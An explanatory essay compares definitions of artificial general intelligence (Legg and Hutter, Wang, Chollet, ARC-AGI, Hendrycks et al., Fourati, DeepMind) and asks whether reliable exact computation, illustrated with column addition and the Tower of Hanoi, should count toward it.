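# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether reliable symbolic computation belongs in them

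## What do "artificial general intelligence" and "symbolic computation" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle many kinds of problem, rather than only the kind its makers had in mind. People disagree about how broad its abilities must be, how good they must be, and whom they should be compared with. This dispute recently became public when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or nearly arrived, with its new model Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

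Part of the disagreement is about exact calculation, which ordinary computers have always done well. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer. He considers it a serious mark against the leading models of the time that they failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle. Judging his argument requires knowing where the term AGI came from, how the models work, and what solving the puzzle involves.

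### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race that nobody could stabilize. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He also noted that such a machine would have exact calculation available to it, through immediate access to "number-crunching processors", as well as databases, and concluded: "Merely to reproduce human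 intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but preferred it to the other options. "Strong AI" already had a separate meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a name for a program as strong at chess as Deep Blue. The new phrase also echoed the "general intelligence", or *g* factor, that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only later.

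A small research community took its name from Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006). In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel describes a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008. He says he learned at the workshop how many researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject to protect their reputations.

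The people who popularized the term AGI wanted to distinguish it from "narrow AI". In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel apply that label to programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebraic calculation. They also discuss the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved the Tower of Hanoi by breaking the goal into smaller subgoals. They write that these "are not really general problems", because the program did no learning. They therefore did not consider a machine's success at this puzzle evidence of general intelligence.

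They left the positive definition loose, partly on purpose. In their introduction to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field has to study. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Pei Wang, 2007), an online introduction that is still updated, describes AGI as the original goal of AI, with a "G" added to separate it from problem-specific work. It quotes an earlier statement that an AGI need not solve everything, but should have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

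Many people have since come to use "AGI" for something smarter than any person, though, as Musser points out, generality and level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

### Language models, reasoning models and tool calls

The present argument centres on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

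A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For a hard problem, the model can write more steps and so use more computation. Marcus cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati which found that the chain of thought does not always match how the model reached its answer.

In a tool call, a model passes part of a task to other software. Suppose someone asks for 48,317 × 2,906. The model can try to predict the digits of the answer one after another, or it can predict the text of a request, in an agreed format, that names a calculator and gives the two numbers. The software around the model, known as the harness, detects the request and runs the calculator. The calculator multiplies the numbers by ordinary arithmetic, and the harness adds the result, 140,409,202, to the text that the model continues from.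 A code interpreter works the same way, except that the model writes a short program and the harness runs it.

### A rule and a learned approximation

Symbolic computation applies explicit rules to symbols, as the calculator does in that example, and the same rule gives the exact result for any input. Column addition, taught at school, is a familiar case. You work from right to left, starting with a carry of 0. In each column, you add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is 10 or more. For 478 + 256, the columns total 14 (write 4, carry 1), 13 (write 3, carry 1) and 7, so the answer is 734.

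Each step in column addition uses two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Anyone who gets those 200 cases right and repeats the step for every column can add numbers of any length, because a longer sum needs more steps but no new knowledge.

A system that learns addition from examples is given sums with their answers, and training adjusts it until its own answers match. Suppose every example has at most five digits, and a shortcut works out each digit of the answer using only its own column and the five columns to the right. The shortcut agrees with the true rule on every such sum because there are no columns further away, so no number of five-digit examples could distinguish the two. But in 9,999,999 + 1, the carry has to travel from the last column to the front, and the shortcut gives 9,000,000 instead of 10,000,000.

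This failure would also be hard to spot, because long chains of carries are rare. In a test on seven-digit sums with random digits, the shortcut would fail about once in 100,000 tries.

The shortcut is an invented example, not evidence of how real models add. A neural network can in principle carry correctly at any length, since an engineer can set the weights of a small network by hand so that it adds column by column without error. The open question is what training produces. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize well within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it, a failure of what researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. His early evidence came from simple arithmetic and sentence prediction in multilayer perceptrons. He calls these the ancestors of today's LLMs, which makes his claim reasonable to test on current models but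 doesn't establish how they will perform.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because its rules take only a few lines, while its solutions can be as long as the tester likes. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C. Disks of different sizes are stacked on peg A, from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to peg C, taking one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

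The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by means of smaller copies of the same puzzle. To move N disks from A to C:

1. Move the top N − 1 disks from A to B, by this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the N − 1 disks from B to C, again by this procedure.

With a single disk, only the second step remains. The procedure never breaks the rules, because the largest disk can sit under any other and so never gets in the way of the smaller ones. For three disks, with 1 the smallest and 3 the largest, it gives seven moves (the table lists each stack from the bottom up):

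| Move | Disk | From → to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | A → C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A → B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C → B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | A → C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B → A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B → C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A → C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 shift the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 bring the smaller ones back on top.

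If T(N) is the number of moves the procedure uses on N disks, then T(1) = 1. For more disks, the procedure solves the puzzle with N − 1 disks twice and makes one move in between, so T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1). So T(N) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with every extra disk, which means T(N) + 1 = 2^N and T(N) = 2^N − 1.

No method uses fewer moves than the recursive procedure. The largest disk has to move, and it can leave peg A only when all the other disks are on one peg and the third peg is empty. Getting them there takes at least as many moves as the best solution for N − 1 disks. After the largest disk has moved for the last time, the others must all move from a single peg to join it, which takes at least that many moves again. So the minimum for N disks is at least twice the minimum for N − 1, plus one for moving the largest disk, and the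 recursive procedure takes exactly that many.

Seven disks need 127 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. The instructions are the same length for twenty disks as for three.

### Method, execution and reliability

A person can fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi because she lacks the method and doesn't see that the solution involves solving the seven-disk puzzle twice. She can also understand the recursion but make an execution error, such as putting a disk on the wrong peg at move 190. A score that records only whether the final position is correct doesn't distinguish between these failures.

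Some tests can separate them. One is to give the model the method. Researchers at Apple did this in the puzzle study that Marcus relies on, and one of the study's lead authors said that having the algorithm did not help the models. Another is to give the model a code interpreter, so that it only has to write the short procedure above and a computer makes the moves. Marcus grants that models can sometimes write such code, but says they don't do so reliably.

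Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it can do, over repeated attempts and varied inputs. An adding system cruder than the last one might decide each carry by checking only whether the two digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more, without counting any carry into that column. With random digits, it would get about 83% of five-digit sums entirely right, but only about 9% of fifty-digit sums. Someone who watched it do three short sums would probably conclude that it can add. Wang warns that in discussions of AGI, the claim that a system "possesses" some capability often rests on one demonstrated instance, which is little evidence about most other cases. With the Tower of Hanoi, people can make the same mistake by inferring ability from one success or inability from one failure. One reader replied to Marcus that a chatbot had solved nine disks without trouble,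 then added that it worked at off-peak hours and not at peak ones.

The first question is what AGI should mean, and in particular whether a system has to compute reliably to qualify. Measurement alone may not answer it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several families of definition and found that they can give different results for the same system. He did all the scoring himself, so the details need an independent check, but the general point is hard to dispute. The second question is what failures on puzzles show. If a model fails the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, it may lack the method, or it may have the method but lose track partway through the 255 moves. The two explanations would have rather different implications for how far off AGI is.

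## Which definitions make AGI a matter of learning and adapting?

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", also co-wrote one of the most exact definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed dozens of existing definitions and condensed them into one, defining intelligence as an agent's general ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a scale that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots, so they didn't make human performance the standard. They suggest that people might not score very highly on this scale, since much of the human brain is specialized for handling signals from human senses.

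### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. Chess, a maze and an arithmetic quiz all fit this description. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards.

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

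- π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever rule picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
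- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a weight of 1/8, and a more complex one with a 10-bit description and a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125. An agent that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. The first agent would gain more by improving from 0.90 to 0.91 in the simple environment than by mastering the complex one.

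Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits those four numbers gives 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average.

The weights also explain why a specialist scores badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would do very well in one fairly complex environment and fail in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation, because the crude program can find some regularity in almost any environment.

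Nobody can compute Υ exactly for a real system. Calculating K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes μ. Running every shorter program can't settle which is shortest, because some never stop and no general procedure can identify all of them. A search may find shorter programs without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition and leave building a test for later, for example by sampling environments at random. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they also say that turning the formula into a practical test isn't straightforward.

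Exact computation raises an agent's score on this measure in any environment that rewards it. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. Because the rule is trivial, the environment has a large weight, and an agent that alternates without error receives the full reward.

Going from three disks to twenty in the Tower of Hanoi multiplies the number of moves by about 150,000, but it adds only a few bits to the description of the puzzle, because only the number of disks changes. If it adds three bits, the twenty-disk puzzle has an eighth of the weight of the three-disk one. So an agent that solves small towers but fails on large ones loses credit for many environments with similar weights. All these weights are tiny, though, because even a short set of rules takes many bits to write down. A failure at long calculations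 would probably matter only in comparing two agents that were nearly equal on simpler things. A calculator on its own would score poorly for the same reason as Deep Blue.

The main objection is to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another, technical problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. If a reference computer used the single bit 0 for the whole of chess and required every other program to start with 1, chess would carry half of the maximum possible total weight, and Deep Blue would be among the most intelligent agents possible.

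Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change the ranking of agents, and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They propose allowing only very simple reference computers, which would exclude the rigged one above, and expect the remaining choice to make little difference to highly intelligent machines. Their answer seems good enough for comparing Deep Blue with a broad learner, but it helps less in comparing two broad systems with different strengths.

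### Goertzel's and Wang's definitions

Legg and Hutter's survey includes definitions by two of the researchers who built up the AGI field. Ben Goertzel's, from 2006, is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Under this definition, exact computation is useful as a means to any complex goal that depends on it. The wording doesn't require breadth, and winning at chess is a complex goal, but Goertzel probably did intend breadth. He claimed that a system he was developing could, given enough resources, do arbitrarily well on the ordering of agents from which Υ derives. Legg and Hutter infer that he sees no great conflict between his definition and theirs.

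In 1995, Pei Wang defined intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". A calculator has all the knowledge and memory it needs for any sum it accepts, so by this definition it has nothing to adapt to and shows no intelligence.

Legg and Hutter think Wang's clause about limited resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them. If someone found a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they no longer had to economize. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. One can reply for Wang that his clause describes the conditions that make adapting necessary, rather than treating a smaller brain as a sign of greater intelligence.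 A system that already had every answer would only have to look them up.

### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because she wasn't born knowing chess and must have learned it with abilities that would help her with other tasks. Chollet argues that we can't infer the same about a machine, because developers can raise its skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Either method raises the machine's score but may not make it better at anything new.

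He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition has four parts: scope, priors, experience and generalization difficulty. The scope is the range of tasks considered and how much each one matters. The other three use the same idea of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well enough is 100 bits long.

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. If 80 of the 100 bits are missing at the start, the priors are 0.2.
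- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, added up over all the steps and divided by 100. Information counts as new until the system has absorbed it, so a slow learner uses up more experience on the same lesson.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets all the training examples right.

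Chollet gives a small example of generalization difficulty. A system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and that 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, has the label "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but it is longer. When the simplest rule for the training examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task doesn't measure intelligence.

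For one task and one course of training, the contribution to a system's intelligence is roughly:

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this fraction over possible courses of training and then over all the tasks in the scope. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with difficulty 0.5, and both have priors of 0.2. The first absorbs everything at once and needs experience of 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. The second has to see much of the material repeatedly and needs 1.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. The first system is therefore twice as intelligent on this task.

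A calculator starts with the whole solution to addition, so its priors are 1. Nothing remains to generalize, so the difficulty for the calculator is 0, and so is its contribution, however many sums it gets right. Chollet explains that a hard-coded program contains the result of an engineer's thinking, and that the intelligence was in that thinking. He compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

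Exact computation still has some value on Chollet's account. A learner has to reach a set level of skill before a task counts, so one that understands column addition but keeps forgetting to carry could fall short. Chollet also suggests that a good learner might be a program-synthesis engine, a system that looks at a few examples and writes an explicit program to handle the rest. The program would do exact symbolic computation, and the system that wrote it would get the credit.

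He also ties general AI to the human range of tasks, because he doubts that it makes sense to place intelligence on an absolute scale, as Legg and Hutter propose. He compares the generality of human minds to that of a fit human body, which can swim, climb and play basketball but couldn't survive on Venus. He lists multiplying ten-digit numbers, which takes too much working memory, among the tasks for which human minds are poorly adapted. This counts against requiring exact long calculation for human-like general intelligence, since a person's general intelligence doesn't include it, though a system might be able to do it.

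A machine that arrived from the factory able to do every job perfectly would have no intelligence under Chollet's formula, because it would have nothing left to learn. Legg and Hutter take the opposite view. They answer the objection that a gigantic table of stored answers could pass a test of behaviour by saying that they don't care how an agent works if it can succeed in a huge range of environments.

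Chollet could answer that nobody can prepare a machine for every situation in advance, so in practice breadth has to come from learning. He agrees that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to get a task done. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker raises a milder objection, doubting that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence but accepting that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim more than that. He says many definitions may be valid and offers his as a guide for research.

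### The three ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as Υ, since it relies on shortest programs that nobody can reliably find. He therefore published a test alongside it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to infer the rule and build the output for a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells.

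Chollet designed the tasks to control the quantities in the definition. He limited experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. He limited priors by using only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early in life and which includes objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private to make generalization necessary, so that developers couldn't solve them first and build in the answers. The tasks also require exact execution, because a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts per grid, partly to forgive slips in filling it in.

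The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its tasks need longer reasoning and often require applying several rules in sequence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed grids with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. It must explore, work out how the game works, guess the goal and carry out a plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a first attempt to formally compare how efficiently people and machines learn. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human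 can". This definition again compares machines with humans, but by how efficiently they learn rather than how skilled they are.

The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the machine's, squared. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, so a machine could do any amount of exact calculation between moves without losing points.

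The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. The average person would score below 100%.

The table gives the main results for each version. The scores are not all comparable, because contest entries run on limited hardware without internet access, while companies can spend far more on their own models.

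| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first public contest | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Top result in the ARC Prize contest | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | by January 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

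The 2020 winner was a symbolic system that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations. For 2024, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, gives a slightly higher figure of 55.5%, for a team called MindsAI. In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Weeks later, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discussed whether o3's 87.5% showed intelligence in the model or a weakness in the test.

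The 24% on ARC-AGI-2 was far below the 85% that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) set for the grand prize. It is weak evidence about the best commercial models, whose progress on that benchmark the foundation describes as strong. On ARC-AGI-3, the rise took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the 62.7%, which was measured with the foundation's standard software. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports 99.9% with software that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests.

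One objection is that high scores on these benchmarks may come from extensive training on similar tasks, the problem Chollet warned about. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether by accident or design. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train it on the results, until few hidden tasks are really new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, such as green for 3.

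ARC-AGI-3 was designed partly to address this problem. Its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, and the public set is small. The foundation also found that aids engineers wrote for particular games didn't reliably help on others. With one such aid, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. On Chollet's view, the 97.1% score mostly reflects the engineers' intelligence.

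These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't establish that the games measure general intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he hadn't quantified how much generalization his tasks required, or shown that success on them predicts success at anything else. The foundation says that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove a system to be AGI. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is still strong evidence that language models can learn unfamiliar rules from a short period of trial and error. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can carry out a known rule thousands of times without a mistake, because the games reward short solutions, while the Tower of Hanoi requires a long one.

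## Which definitions compare the machine with people?

Shane Legg's everyday definition of AGI compares the machine with people, although his formula for universal intelligence does not. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, quotes Legg as telling an interviewer in 2025 that an AGI can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things and which people this definition covers.

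Some researchers define artificial general intelligence by a list of mental abilities, and others by a scale of performance. OpenAI and Microsoft have defined it by the work it can do and the money it can make.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors, including Marcus.

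They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which is based on more than a century of testing, to decide what a well-educated adult can do. When many people take several tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but some scores correlate more strongly than others. Suppose that vocabulary scores correlate strongly with general-knowledge scores, and that scores for mentally rotating shapes correlate strongly with scores for mentally folding them, but that the correlation between the two pairs is weaker. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, would suggest two broad abilities, one for knowledge and one for visual processing.

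The full theory has three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues turn the middle layer into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and count a system that earns all 100 as an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

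| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
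| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days of other activity | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights deliberately, because they don't claim to know which abilities matter most in an AI. They don't give on-the-spot reasoning more than 10 points, even though it predicts people's performance on many other tests, because the same correlation may not hold for machines. This caution seems right, but it also weakens the case for using domains drawn from clusters in human test scores, since a machine's abilities could cluster quite differently.

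Within a domain, the rules for awarding points vary a good deal:

- Science is worth 2 points. A system earns 1 if it gets the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit, in one of physics, chemistry and biology. Doing so in two subjects earns both points.
- Finding the rule behind a pattern is worth 4 points, 2 for puzzles described in words and 2 for the same kind of puzzle in pictures. In each format, a system gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th.
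- Avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) is worth 4 points, all or nothing. The system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. Neither model earned these points.
- Each of ten speed tests is worth 1 point, which a system earns by matching the average well-educated adult. Time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

Many of the pass marks are only guides, and a person makes the final judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues say that different graders could reasonably arrive at different totals. They defend this flexibility by arguing that fixed questions go out of date and that developers can train a model on them. A difference of a few points between two systems therefore means little, but the rise from 27 to 57 is too large to be explained by differences in grading.

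### The weight of arithmetic and consistency

Arithmetic is worth 2 of the 100 points. One point is for calculations with numbers of up to five digits, such as 2,405 × 61, and the other is for simple word problems. The grader turns off all tools, so the model has to calculate the answers itself. The speed domain gives another point for quickly doing easy calculations such as 9 × 10 × 11. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned all three points.

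A system that failed only these tests would still score 97%. In practice it would probably lose more, since algebra and physics also need arithmetic. Other tests require following a rule exactly, but they are short or carry little weight. One point is for updating a short list through a series of operations. Another point, for planning, requires at least 90% on two sets of problems, one of which involves stacking blocks into a required arrangement. The block problems are the closest in the scheme to the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-5 earned the planning point.

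Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for consistency over repeated attempts. A model earns both arithmetic points by scoring above 95% on a standard set of school word problems, provided it hasn't simply memorized the answers, so it can get almost one problem in twenty wrong without losing a point. They give a score above 85% as an example of "reliably" solving sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. They do recommend rewording questions to see whether a model still gets them right, which tests reliability over varied inputs. But a grader following their rules could ask each question only once, and so wouldn't find out whether the model answers the same question correctly every time.

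This omission may be consistent with the definition, since the aim is to match well-educated adults, who also sometimes make arithmetic mistakes. But it means a system could reach 100% and still lack the reliability that Marcus wants.

### Whether strengths should offset weaknesses

GPT-5's 57% includes a zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the domain scores lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because weakness in one holds the others back. Someone who can't retain new information, for example, will have trouble learning anything that builds on it.

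He proposes a stricter kind of average as a remedy. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so scores of 100 and 20 give √2,000, or about 45. The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so the same scores give 2 / (1/100 + 1/20), or about 33. The table compares three imaginary systems with two abilities each.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
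|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 45 | 33 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

All three means belong to one family. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen exponent p, the generalized mean is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean and with p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. Lowering p further brings the result closer to the lowest score. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the published total.)

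As support, he notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting, are closer to its score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. These matches are weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, and a benchmark with easier puzzles would have matched the higher figure.

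The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. With that substitute, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If the substitute were 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39% and his combined score about 36%. We can't determine from the original tests which substitute is more accurate, because the smallest step within a domain is one point out of ten.

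The combined score is also extremely sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but his formula would more than double the combined score, to about 55%. He sees this as an advantage because it rewards developers for fixing the worst weakness. That is reasonable if the weakness cripples the whole system, but less so for some of the other domains. A deaf adult with excellent abilities elsewhere might score close to zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put her general intelligence close to zero too.

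Hendrycks and colleagues had already accepted much of the objection. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains with the total. They also describe how developers use a system's other strengths to work around such gaps. Fourati likewise says that no single number can capture general intelligence. He is right that the ordinary average can hide a serious gap. But his replacement seems no better founded as a measure of how far GPT-5 is from AGI, and a reader learns more from the ten separate scores than from either number.

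### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, also divide human cognition into ten parts in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The parts are not quite the same, and the paper gives no total. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

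They propose three steps for evaluating a system:

1. Give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that its developers couldn't have trained it on.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least finished upper secondary school.
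3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

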